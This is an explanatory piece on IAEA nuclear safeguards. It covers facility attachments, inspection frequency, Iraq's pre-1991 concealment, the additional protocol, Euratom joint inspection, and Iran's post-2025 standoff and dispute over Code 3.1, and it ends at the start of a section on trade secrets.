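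According to Nuclear Engineering International, IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. That is a rough average of 11 days per location, but the time varies widely, because a hospital with a little uranium and a reprocessing plant each count as one location. A calendar day in the field is also not the same unit as a person-day of inspection.

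From the late 1980s the IAEA based its effort at declared plants on an internal set of rules, the Safeguards Criteria, which specified the activities for each type of plant and material. The main influence on frequency was a set of timeliness goals. Inspectors should be able to detect an abrupt diversion of a significant quantity within:

- one month for unirradiated "direct use" material, such as separated plutonium, which needs no further enrichment or irradiation before use in a weapon;
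- three months for direct use material that is still in irradiated form, such as plutonium in spent fuel;
- one year for other material, such as low-enriched uranium.

The rules also specified how likely inspectors should be to detect a diversion, from 20 percent for low-priority checks to 90 percent for the highest-priority ones. The rules assumed that every state might be able to turn diverted material into weapons material, whether or not it had a plant that could do so. In its 2014 paper, the IAEA noted as a further weakness that the rules listed the activities but not their technical objectives, so staff tended to concentrate on completing the list.

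### State-level approaches and annual plans

The IAEA has been moving from this checklist to what it calls the state-level concept, a term it has used since 2004. It now plans inspections by looking at a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, but it must still stay within the limits of the state's agreement.

IAEA staff first work out the technically plausible ways a state with a comprehensive agreement could obtain material for a weapon. A country with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor, for example, could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium at another secret site. The staff set an objective of detecting each step. They then rank the objectives and choose measures for each, preferably more than one so that they can compare costs. A step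 gets more attention if it appears in several possible routes or is close to weapons-usable material.

The resulting document is called a state-level safeguards approach. The IAEA carries it out through an annual implementation plan, which sets how often inspectors visit a plant and how much they do there. Unlike an attachment, the approach is an internal IAEA document. The agency consults the state about it, particularly about work in the field, but the state does not sign it. Any change in frequency must still fit within the agreement and the Subsidiary Arrangements. The attachment still governs where inspectors may go, but the IAEA now makes an important part of the decision on timing in a document that the state does not control.

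By August 2014 the IAEA had such approaches for 53 states. Each had an additional protocol in force and had received the IAEA's "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. For states without that conclusion, the IAEA planned to write approaches gradually and to keep the old criteria as the main basis for its work at declared plants.

Technology also affects the number of visits. At the end of 2013 the IAEA had 278 systems sending data from cameras and radiation detectors at 123 facilities to its headquarters, and it used short-notice random inspections at 46 facilities. These inspections can be combined with an electronic "mailbox", where the operator files time-stamped figures on the plant's operations and cannot withdraw them. Because the operator does not know when an inspector will arrive, it has to commit to each figure before finding out whether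 anyone will check it. A random visit can therefore lend credibility to many entries that nobody inspects in person.

### Objections to the state-level concept

At the Board's meetings in September 2013, some member states questioned the concept and asked for more information. The IAEA held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014 and replied in the supplementary paper that August. It did not name those states, but its assurances indicate what worried them.

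One concern was that the IAEA was giving itself new powers without an amendment. The agency answered that the concept would neither add rights or obligations for either side nor change the interpretation of existing ones. It said the concept would adjust only the frequency and intensity of measures already in the agreements, and would not replace an additional protocol. This legal position is consistent with paragraphs 78 to 81, which already give the IAEA discretion below the ceiling. In practice, though, a fixed schedule that a state was used to could now change.

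States also sought assurance that politics would not decide who got more inspections. The IAEA replied that its analysis of possible routes to a weapon involves no judgement about whether a state intends to follow one. It named six factors that it would take into account and called the list exhaustive:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about the state;
- the state's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities;
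- the technical capabilities of its accounting system;
- the IAEA's ability to use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring;
- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation;
- the IAEA's experience of safeguards in the state.

The agency described all six as objective. The first four are fairly easy to check from outside. Cooperation and experience depend more on judgment, and a government that has quarreled with the IAEA over one issue may suspect that it is being inspected more often because of the quarrel.

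The IAEA promised uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement and said it did not aim to shift effort from one group of states to another. Uniform procedures can still lead to different numbers of inspections in two countries with similar reactors, and the concept would save little if they did not. The IAEA also promised to consult a state before changing how it carries out measures in the field, whereas it needs the state's consent to alter an attachment.

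### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and regular inspections, but for years it ran a secret nuclear weapons program that the IAEA did not detect. Part of the program was at Al Tuwaitha, a nuclear research center that inspectors visited. The IAEA learned how much it had missed after the 1991 Gulf War, when a UN Security Council resolution gave it far wider rights than any safeguards agreement did.

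Iraq had declared three facilities at Tuwaitha, two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory, and inspectors checked the declared material in them. Iraqi scientists had also worked in other buildings on the site that Iraq had never declared and inspectors had never entered, some of them next to the inspected ones. There they had separated plutonium from secretly irradiated uranium, converted uranium into the forms needed for enrichment, built and tested equipment for electromagnetic enrichment, and worked on neutron initiators, the devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb.

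Routine inspectors could not enter those buildings because they were not strategic points. A longer list of strategic points in the attachments would not have solved the problem, because the IAEA chooses these points from the design information for a declared facility, and Iraq had supplied none for those buildings. Without that information, the IAEA could not use design verification there either. Ad hoc access would not have helped, because it depends on some indication that nuclear material is present.

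The IAEA could formally request a special inspection, but it needed grounds to do so. Before the war, at least one member state had suspected Al Tarmiya, a site away from Tuwaitha where Iraq built an electromagnetic enrichment plant. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up such a lead without much stronger evidence. Governments tracking Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge program did not give the IAEA evidence of specific sites, perhaps because they had none.

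Iraq also used material that the agreement left largely outside inspection. It produced more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate at Al Qaim and fed it to an undeclared conversion plant. INFCIRC/153 did not require Iraq to report that production, because the concentrate was not yet pure enough to be subject to the full accounting procedures. Iraq also ran small experiments at Tuwaitha with nuclear material that it had properly exempted from safeguards under the allowance for small quantities.

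Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the text of INFCIRC/153 and partly to habit. The IAEA concentrated on declared material and did not systematically review even published information. Some improvements needed no new legal authority. In 1995 the Board accepted that inspectors could take environmental samples wherever they already had access. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for traces of nuclear work. Because these traces can spread, a sample from an existing strategic point can reveal work in the next building without any change to the attachment.

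### Complementary access

The additional protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997, gives inspectors a right called complementary access, which an agreement based on INFCIRC/153 could not provide. Inspectors may go anywhere on the site of a declared facility, including every building. They may also seek access to other locations connected with the nuclear industry, and to places anywhere in the state, when the IAEA has a question or finds an inconsistency in its information. The protocol also allows environmental sampling at places other than declared facilities.

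The model protocol, INFCIRC/540, sets the notice period at 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site for an inspection or design verification and ask to see another building there. At a place like Tuwaitha, an inspector who had finished at the reactor could ask to enter the laboratory next door the same afternoon. The state may require managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question without seeing sensitive information, but the facility attachment does not affect which building they choose.

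The protocol also gives the IAEA more information about where to look. States report on research that does not involve nuclear material, on the manufacture of certain specialized equipment such as enrichment components, and on uranium mines. The IAEA had once proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment, with verification, but the negotiators limited the burden by requiring regular reports only on exports, with no systematic checking. A secret plant far from any declared site could still go unnoticed if the IAEA had no information pointing to it.

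These rights apply only where a state has accepted them. In March 2009, six non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT with more than one nuclear facility had not brought a protocol into force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. By March 2024 the IAEA counted 142 states with a protocol in force. In a state without one, inspectors who want to enter an undeclared building beside a declared reactor must either persuade the government to let them in or request a special inspection.

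## Negotiating an attachment, and inspecting without one

A routine inspector has no strategic points to visit until the IAEA and the state agree on them. INFCIRC/153 requires the state to provide design information on existing plants while it discusses the Subsidiary Arrangements with the IAEA. The IAEA picks areas and points from this information, the national authority accepts them or proposes others, and the two sides bring the result into force by an exchange of notes. The plant's operator supplies most of the facts and has to work under the resulting attachment, but is not a party to it. The government then needs a domestic legal instrument to make the operator comply.

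### The operator's part: the American rule

The NRC's *§ 75.15 Facility attachments* requires the agency to give the operator of an American plant a "reasonable opportunity" to take part in developing the attachment, and to review and comment on the text before the United States agrees to it. The operator has the same opportunity with later amendments and receives a copy of the finished document. Only the safeguards agreement itself may limit this opportunity.

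The NRC then amends the plant's license to put the attachment into effect. The amendments cover, among other things:

- the boundaries of the material balance areas;
- the kinds of plant modification that the operator must report in advance;
- the losses and changes of containment that require a special report;
- the actions the operator must take when an inspector asks for them.

The list omits the number of inspections, which is a limit on the IAEA and so has no obvious place in a company's license. The amendment may refer to the attachment, so a license can bind the operator without reproducing the confidential text.

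An operator cannot block an amendment, because the NRC can order a change to the license. The operator has the most influence while the United States and the IAEA are still negotiating the text, because the NRC cannot rewrite it alone once they have agreed. Suppose the owner of the invented fuel plant dislikes the camera over the cylinder door because it would also film a customer's containers. During the comment period, the owner can suggest a different angle, which American negotiators can take to the IAEA. Once the attachment is in force, a change that departs from it needs the agreement of both the United States and the IAEA.

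### Euratom as a second inspectorate

The European Commission itself inspects civilian nuclear plants in the European Union under the Euratom Treaty of 1957. It also negotiates the Subsidiary Arrangements with the IAEA, under directives from the Council of member states' ministers.

The Commission sets its own rules for each installation, called "particular safeguard provisions", in an individual decision addressed to the operator. It first consults closely with the operator and the member state. The provisions date back to the Commission's Regulation No 3227/76, and Regulation No 302/2005 kept them. Each decision fixes the installation's material balance areas and key measurement points, the design changes that need advance notice, the frequency of physical inventories, and arrangements for surveillance and sampling. Much of this overlaps with a facility attachment, but the decision binds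 the operator directly, as a license amendment does in the United States.

When Euratom's seven non-nuclear-weapon members accepted IAEA safeguards in the 1970s, their plants became subject to both Euratom and IAEA inspection, and each inspectorate needed to reach its own conclusion. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979), written for a similar agreement with the United Kingdom, describes the difficulty of dividing the work. In 1971–72 the parties drew up "rules and methods" for calculating inspection effort, but Euratom and the IAEA reached a compromise on applying them only after "lengthy and difficult discussions". The Council approved the central element of this compromise, the "Joint Team", in September 1977.

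Joint Teams from the IAEA and Euratom inspect enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and others with significant amounts of plutonium or high-enriched uranium. The inspectors share one set of working papers and divide the tasks. Any team member may do a task that needs only one person, but both organizations must be present for a task that needs more. Each organization gets identical copies of the data and can analyze samples separately. Neither side commands the team, but requests to the operator normally go through the Euratom inspector, and the IAEA inspector comes along whenever the IAEA thinks it necessary.

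The British draft gives examples of the resulting effort at hypothetical plants. The last column of this table applies the INFCIRC/153 formulas to the same plants.

| Example plant | Euratom person-days a year | IAEA person-days a year | IAEA ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breeder reactor | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Reprocessing plant, 1,000 kg of plutonium a year | 670 | 630 | 949 |
| Mixed plutonium and uranium fuel plant, 300 kg of plutonium a year | 530 | 500 | 520 |

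The IAEA's share is within 4 percent of the ceiling at the fuel plant and about two thirds of the ceiling at the reprocessing plant. The operator of the reprocessing plant would host a total of 1,300 person-days of inspection a year. The two larger totals each include an allowance for visits to strategic points beyond those listed in two codes of the attachment. At the reprocessing plant this allowance is 80 days for each inspectorate, which, according to a note, is not based on a calculation.

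The 1977 compromise also made the older documents difficult to change. By 1979 the rules of 1971–72 no longer fitted the way the teams worked, but the Commission feared that updating them would endanger the settlement with the IAEA. It left the old rules for the seven states as they were and wrote a completely different text for the United Kingdom, which included a promise that similar conditions would lead to similar safeguards there.

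Euratom obtained some terms that differ from the IAEA's blank model. The British draft allows 60 days to report inventory changes and material balances, while the model allows 30. It also has the Commission write the first version of an attachment. For a new plant, the Commission sends the IAEA the design information and a complete proposal for the attachment at least 30 days before the plant is due to start. If the Commission waited until that deadline, the IAEA would have 30 days to examine the design and negotiate the text before the plant started.

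### The 90-day target

Paragraph 40 of INFCIRC/153 commits the state and the IAEA to make every effort to bring the Subsidiary Arrangements into force within 90 days of the agreement. An extension requires the consent of both, but the paragraph sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

The British agreement entered into force on 14 August 1978, so the target date was 12 November of that year. The Commission presented the draft arrangements to the Council for approval on 31 October 1979, 443 days after the agreement took effect. In its covering note, the Commission said that the attachments, one for each plant or part of a plant on the British list, still had to be negotiated.

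Some of this delay had causes specific to the British case. The United Kingdom is a nuclear-weapon state that had volunteered its civilian plants, so a late start did not leave a possible new nuclear power unchecked. Three parties had to agree instead of two, and a European council of ministers voted on the Subsidiary Arrangements, which the IAEA's Board does not do. One case cannot show how often the IAEA and other states miss the target, but in this one a cooperative government with a working inspectorate missed it by almost a year.

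### Inspecting before an attachment exists

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may apply its procedures to the nuclear material in the state's initial inventory once the agreement is in force, even if the Subsidiary Arrangements are not. Article 13 of the model additional protocol follows the same pattern and sets its own 90-day target for any arrangements that either side requests.

Under this rule a state cannot lawfully keep inspectors out by prolonging the talks. The invented fuel plant's laboratory, for example, would stay open to ad hoc visits while the talks lasted, and the annual ceilings would not restrict those visits because they cover only routine inspections. The operator therefore has reasons to want an attachment, which would tell it where inspectors may go and roughly how much staff time they will take.

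Delay also hampers the IAEA, since its cameras and seals depend on the Subsidiary Arrangements. Without an attachment, there is no agreed loss limit for special reports, no schedule for physical inventories at the plant, and no agreed description of the records the operator must keep for each material balance area. Inspectors would have to remeasure material that a seal could have protected since their last visit. A government that objects more to permanent cameras than to visitors may still find it convenient to negotiate slowly, especially at a large plant where inspectors cannot remeasure everything.

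The default rule also affects what each side will accept. Suppose the IAEA asks for nine strategic points at a plant and the state offers six. If the talks fail, the IAEA keeps its ad hoc access, so it can refuse the offer unless six points, together with the seals and cameras, are better than what it already has. If no inspection could begin until both sides had signed, refusing the offer would leave the IAEA with no access, and the state would lose nothing by delaying. The IAEA would then be under pressure to accept six points or even fewer.

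The rule still leaves a gap like the one at Tuwaitha, because ad hoc access requires some indication of nuclear material. The rule also establishes what the IAEA is entitled to do, but it does not force a government to let inspectors in.

### Iran's damaged plants and the Cairo agreement

Paragraph 40 covers plants whose paperwork the two sides have not yet finished. In Iran, the IAEA has had to deal with plants that no longer match the information it holds. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June.

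The IAEA assessed that the attacks affected seven declared facilities containing nuclear material: three enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and four plants at Isfahan that convert uranium or make fuel. The attacks also damaged a reactor under construction at Khondab. The IAEA's reports on Iran discuss "safeguards approaches", the agency's technical plans for each plant, rather than the confidential attachments. But an attachment written before June 2025 is very unlikely to describe these plants correctly now, because a listed measurement point may be under rubble and a camera position may no longer exist.

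Iran may also have moved the material. On the day of the first strikes, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the IAEA that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran must declare any transfer from a safeguarded plant. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 percent, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity in high-enriched uranium.

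On 2 July 2025 Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until its Supreme National Security Council found that certain conditions had been met. The September edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes the talks that followed. On 14 August Iran proposed a "new Arrangement". For undamaged plants, the IAEA would have to submit its inspection requests case by case. For damaged plants, Iran would deliver a report within one month of the two sides finalizing the arrangement, and they would then "negotiate and agree on the arrangements for cooperation".

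This would have reversed the default rule at the damaged plants by denying inspectors access until Iran agreed to terms, with no deadline for agreeing. Grossi replied the next day that implementation of the safeguards agreement could not be suspended under any circumstances. He asked for updated design questionnaires and for special reports on the enriched uranium at the damaged plants, and offered to discuss how inspectors would enter. He was also ready to discuss new safeguards approaches that took account of Iran's security concerns, provided they left both sides' rights and obligations intact.

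On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on practical steps. According to the November edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran would report on the damaged plants and their material "at the earliest possible time". The IAEA would continue to give advance notice of inspections at the other plants. The two sides would review the safeguards approach for each facility at a technical level. The Cairo agreement did not change the safeguards agreement itself.

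Iran applied the Cairo agreement only in part. On 10 and 11 September the IAEA notified Iran of visits to undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, but Iran at first allowed only work at the Tehran Research Reactor. It later opened three other facilities on the same Tehran site. Iran counted 11 inspections in the country between late August and 11 November, some of them at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. It did not provide the report on the damaged plants, and no inspector entered them. In a letter of 11 November, Iran made any cooperation conditional on a decision by its Supreme National Security Council.

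On 20 November the IAEA's Board passed a resolution requiring Iran to report without delay on its enriched uranium and the bombed sites. The same day, Iran declared the ten-week-old Cairo agreement terminated. A Reuters account in Kayhan Life (2025) described this as a reaction to the resolution.

Its end did not change Iran's obligations under the safeguards agreement. But in a February 2026 letter, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under the threat of further attack. Using satellite images, the IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 60 percent. It asked to check the material, and Iran refused. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), issued in June, reports that American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February and again halted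 inspections. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June but to no other Iranian facility.

An outdated attachment matters here because ad hoc access to the initial inventory ends once the Subsidiary Arrangements specify strategic points. If the old attachments remain in force, routine inspectors have a right to enter the old points, but not a tunnel that may now hold the uranium. Iran and the IAEA can replace an attachment only by agreement. The article that requires this is also the one the IAEA relies on in its separate dispute with Iran over early design information. Inspectors may still verify the design of a declared plant. The missing special report from Iran matters for more than its accounting figures, because it would also give the IAEA a ground for a special inspection to check it.

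The IAEA faces a more basic difficulty with a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to start by examining the design documents, either on site or at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran, but Iran did not arrange it. According to the Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), the IAEA still did not know in November exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Without the location, the IAEA cannot draw the plant's material balance areas.

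The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. At a briefing there on 27 October, Grossi suggested that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help with practical problems at the damaged plants. Iran replied on 3 November that American threats had removed the conditions for normal safeguards. Both statements appear in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's condensed text of the IAEA's report of 13 November. In the same report the IAEA urged "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

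Iran has not rejected safeguards in principle. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) quotes Iran's "firm commitment" to resume them in full once conditions allow. But Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi made access to the damaged plants depend on a permanent end to the war and on Iran's other terms, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran at the Board to readmit inspectors and accused it of "stonewalling".

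Damage and outdated documents can explain only part of the impasse. The IAEA counts 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect, including the three Bushehr units. In the autumn of 2026, inspectors verified the physical inventory at Bushehr and began preparing for the transfer of spent fuel to a new dry store. During the same period, Iran gave them no access to the other ten facilities, although the attacks had not changed those sites in any way that would require a new list of strategic points.

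## The dispute with Iran over Code 3.1

Iran and the IAEA were arguing over a Subsidiary Arrangement long before the 2025 attacks. They disagree about Code 3.1 of the General Part, which sets how early a state must describe a new nuclear plant to the IAEA. Iran accepted a stricter version of the code in 2003 and has since twice stopped applying it without the IAEA's consent.

### The old deadline and the new one

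Article 42 of Iran's safeguards agreement requires design information on a new plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters it, and leaves the time limit to the Subsidiary Arrangements. The original Code 3.1 normally allowed the state to wait until 180 days before the plant was due to receive its first nuclear material. Under the modified code, the state must provide preliminary information as soon as it decides to build the plant or to authorize construction, whichever comes first. It must then send fuller information as the design develops, through construction and commissioning.

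Suppose a government decides in January 2026 to build a reactor and expects the first fuel on 1 January 2032. Under the old code it could wait until 5 July 2031 to send the design information, when the reactor would be almost finished. Under the modified code it would owe the first information in January 2026. Inspectors could then compare the buildings with the drawings while workers were still pouring concrete, and the IAEA could ask for a camera mount or a measurement point before a change became expensive. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) also justifies early access as a way to make sure that nobody builds a diversion route into the plant.

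The IAEA's Board decided on the change in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret program. The old deadline allowed a state to build an entire enrichment plant without telling anyone. If a foreign government found the site, the state could reply that the 180 days had not yet begun. Under the modified code, failing to declare the construction site is itself a violation.

### From acceptance to the second halt

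Iran accepted the modified code in a letter of 26 February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz.

On 29 March 2007 Iran wrote that it would return to the 180-day rule. The IAEA's Director General objected the next day. On 13 April Iran added that its decision meant there was no longer any justification for a visit to verify the design of a heavy-water reactor at Arak, which was in the early stages of construction. It also sent no design information for a power plant at Darkhovin that its officials had publicly announced.

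In September 2009 the world learned of another Iranian enrichment plant, built in secret near Qom and now known as Fordow. The United States claimed that construction had begun before March 2007, when Iran still accepted the modified code. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2009), argued that Iran had broken its obligations whether it decided to build the plant before or after that date. In his view, Iran should have reported an earlier decision at once, and the modified code still applied to a later one because Iran could not drop it without the IAEA's permission. Under the old code, Iran would not have had to tell the IAEA about the plant until 180 days before the first uranium was due.

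In 2010 UN Security Council resolution 1929 required Iran to apply the modified code. Iran rejected the Council's resolutions as illegal. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief and agreed to apply the code again. It also began applying its additional protocol provisionally on 16 January 2016. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran's parliament later passed a law aimed at getting sanctions lifted. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the protocol and the modified code.

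### The IAEA's argument

The IAEA's case has four premises:

1. Iran's safeguards agreement requires early design information and leaves the deadline to the Subsidiary Arrangements.
2. Iran accepted the modified deadline in 2003, which made it part of Iran's Subsidiary Arrangements.
3. Under Article 39 of the agreement, the two sides can change the arrangements only by agreeing to do so.
4. The IAEA has not agreed to bring back the 180-day rule or to suspend the modified code.

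If all four are true, Iran still owes design information from the moment it decides to build.

The wording of Article 42 supports the first premise, and Iran's 2003 letter supports the second. The third requires more interpretation. Article 39 allows the two sides to extend or change the arrangements by agreement, but it does not mention suspension or use the word "only". The IAEA's reading is still the more natural one, because the requirement for agreement would have no purpose if a state could restore an old text by sending a letter. On the fourth premise, the IAEA refused its consent in 2007 and told Iran again in February 2024 that Iran could not change or suspend the arrangements alone.

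### Iran's reasons

Iran has given different reasons for the two halts. In the *Communication Dated 5 March 2014 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2014), it wrote that it had applied the modified code "voluntarily" from 2003 and had suspended it because of the Security Council's resolutions. But states enter all safeguards agreements voluntarily, so this does not establish a right to leave one part of the agreement. Iran could point out that the IAEA's Board had reported it to the Council in 2006, but Article 39 makes no exception for a state with a grievance against the Board.

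Iran cites the 2015 deal to justify the second halt. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), notes that the deal lists the modified code among Iran's commitments. Iran says paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal allowed it to stop applying the code after the United States withdrew and the European parties failed to keep their promises. In an earlier note, from March 2024, the mission described the code as one of several voluntary transparency measures "beyond" the safeguards agreement.

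This argument has some force, because a state does not normally need to promise something it already owes. But by 2015 Iran had not applied the code for eight years and denied that it had to, so the other governments had good reason to want the promise in writing. Iran itself said in its 2014 letter that it began applying the code in 2003, twelve years before the deal. The IAEA was also not a party to the deal, so a right to stop performing commitments under the deal would not change Iran's arrangement with the IAEA, and the obligation from 2003 would remain.

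Iran also cites a law its parliament passed before the second halt, the "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests", which limits Iran to its obligations under the safeguards agreement. Iran's atomic energy organization suggested that the IAEA had accepted this limit. In a note of 22 February 2021, reported in IRNA's *Iran's AEO explanation on joint statement with IAEA* (2021), the organization said that the IAEA had emphasized respect for the law in their joint statement. The note said that access under the protocol and the deal would end, and only Iran's "safeguard commitments" would continue.

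But acknowledging that a law exists is different from agreeing to change Code 3.1, and the IAEA has reminded Iran of the obligation many times since. The note's wording also leaves open the main disagreement, which is whether the modified code is part of Iran's safeguards commitments. If it is, as Articles 39 and 42 suggest, it should have continued along with the rest. Under treaty law, a state also generally cannot use a domestic statute to justify failing to carry out an international agreement.

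One could argue more broadly that a deadline cannot bind Iran unless its parliament has approved it. This is a good argument against Iran being bound by the additional protocol, a separate agreement that it signed on 18 December 2003 but never brought into force. It is weaker against Code 3.1, because Article 39, in force since 1974, is meant to allow such deadline changes without a new vote.

The legal scholar Dan Joyner raised a more basic objection, that Subsidiary Arrangements may have no legal force at all. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) contrasts this with Acton's view that they are essentially contracts between the IAEA and the state. Joyner's view has some support, since governments make the arrangements without a Board vote and much of their content is technical. But states also depend on the arrangements for protection, because if they were not binding, the IAEA could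 disregard the list of strategic points too.

### Whether a breach of the code is a breach of the agreement

The IAEA's legal adviser took a middle position in March 2009. He said Iran could not suspend the code unilaterally, so its failure to send design information was "inconsistent with" its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements. But he found it difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because Article 42 is broadly worded and the IAEA had accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying it for some 22 years before the 1992 change. He also noted that more than 60 states with little nuclear material, whose agreements included a protocol suspending most of the usual procedures, were not yet bound by a similar rule.

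He was firmer about the Arak reactor. Code 3.1 sets when a state must send design information, while Article 48 of the agreement gives the IAEA a continuing right to verify information it has already received. Iran's refusal to let inspectors in was therefore inconsistent with the agreement itself. Iran could argue about the deadline for describing a new plant, but going back to the old deadline did not allow it to refuse inspections at a plant it had already described.

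The IAEA has since used stronger language. Its February 2026 report describes Iran's failure to apply the modified code as "contrary to its NPT Safeguards Agreement", but does not explain how this fits with the 2009 opinion. One possible explanation is that Iran remains the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement in force that does not apply the modified code. This makes the legal adviser's comparison with other states much weaker, but does not affect his point about the wording of Article 42.

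The Security Council's resolutions also give the IAEA a legal basis that does not depend on Article 39. The 2015 deal had set these resolutions aside, but according to the Board they have applied again since 28 September 2025. Iran considers their return null and void, so the two sides now also disagree about whether the resolutions apply. The safeguards agreement allows arbitration, but neither side appears to have taken the dispute over Code 3.1 to a tribunal.

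### What the IAEA does not know

Iran's refusal to apply the code explains only some of the information the IAEA now lacks. Much of the rest is missing because of the attacks and Iran's refusal to give inspectors access.

| What the IAEA lacks | Main cause | Would applying the modified code supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early design information on newly announced reactors | Iran's halt to the code in 2021 | Yes |
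| Precise location of the enrichment plant at Isfahan | The halt to the code, then the attacks and Iran's refusal | Probably, if Iran had applied it when it decided to build |
| Whereabouts of the enriched uranium at the bombed plants | The attacks and Iran's refusal to report or give access | No |
| Number of centrifuges | No access to the workshops since February 2021 | No |
| Answers about undeclared material at undeclared sites | Iran's limited cooperation since 2019 | No |

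Iran's planned reactors are the simplest case. In June 2023 Iran's atomic energy organization announced it had chosen locations for new power reactors and a research reactor. That November its head, Mohammad Eslami, said excavation for the main building of a planned reactor, the IR-360, would begin within days. Excavation follows a decision to build, so the modified code required Iran to send preliminary design information. The IAEA says it has received no early design information for any of the newly announced reactors. Iran says it has provided general information about its plans and will send the rest "in due time", an answer consistent with the 180-day rule.

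Iran stopped applying the code more than four years before the first strikes, so the attacks cannot explain this gap. A threat to inspectors at a bombed plant also does not prevent officials from sending drawings of a reactor they have not yet built, although a government that fears air strikes does have reason to keep the location of a new site secret.

It is harder to tell which deadlines Iran missed for the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it declared on 12 June 2025. Under the modified code, Iran should have sent preliminary information when it decided to build the plant, so the IAEA could have known about the site months or years earlier. If uranium had already arrived, or was due within 180 days, Iran would normally have missed the old deadline too. The IAEA cannot tell whether it did, because it does not know whether the plant holds any nuclear material.

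After the declaration, Code 3.1 mattered less, because the attacks and then Iran's refusals kept inspectors out. In February 2026 Iran said the enrichment plant had been "subjected to" attack. The IAEA cannot check this without knowing where the plant is. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but one senior diplomat said its location was still unknown.

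### The Board's resolutions

In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to apply the modified code and described it as a legal obligation (IAEA, 2025). But when the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, it relied on Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities, not on Code 3.1. The legal adviser had explained in 2009 that the IAEA's Statute does not specially define "non-compliance", and that the Board has to judge how serious a state's conduct is.

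The Board addressed the code again on 10 June 2026, in a resolution published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The Board stressed Iran's legal obligation to apply the modified code and said that Iran could not amend or suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Board asked the Director General to send the Council the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had proposed the resolution, complained in their statement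 that Iran was still not applying the modified code "while it continues developing new facilities" (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

Russia and China then opposed holding a Security Council meeting on the report. According to Tabnak, the Council overruled them by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions, in a procedural vote, where no member has a veto. Both countries could still veto any new measure against Iran, and the Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely.

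The Board appears to have adopted no new resolution on Iran at its November meeting. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026), drawing on Iranian media, reports that Iran, Russia and China repeated Iran's condition that attacks and threats must end first, and asked for credible assurances that neither would recur. In Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*, Iran's mission calls the findings in the Board's resolutions "ultra vires", or beyond the Board's legal powers. A further resolution declaring that Code 3.1 binds Iran would face the same objection.

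## Inspecting plants that hold trade secrets

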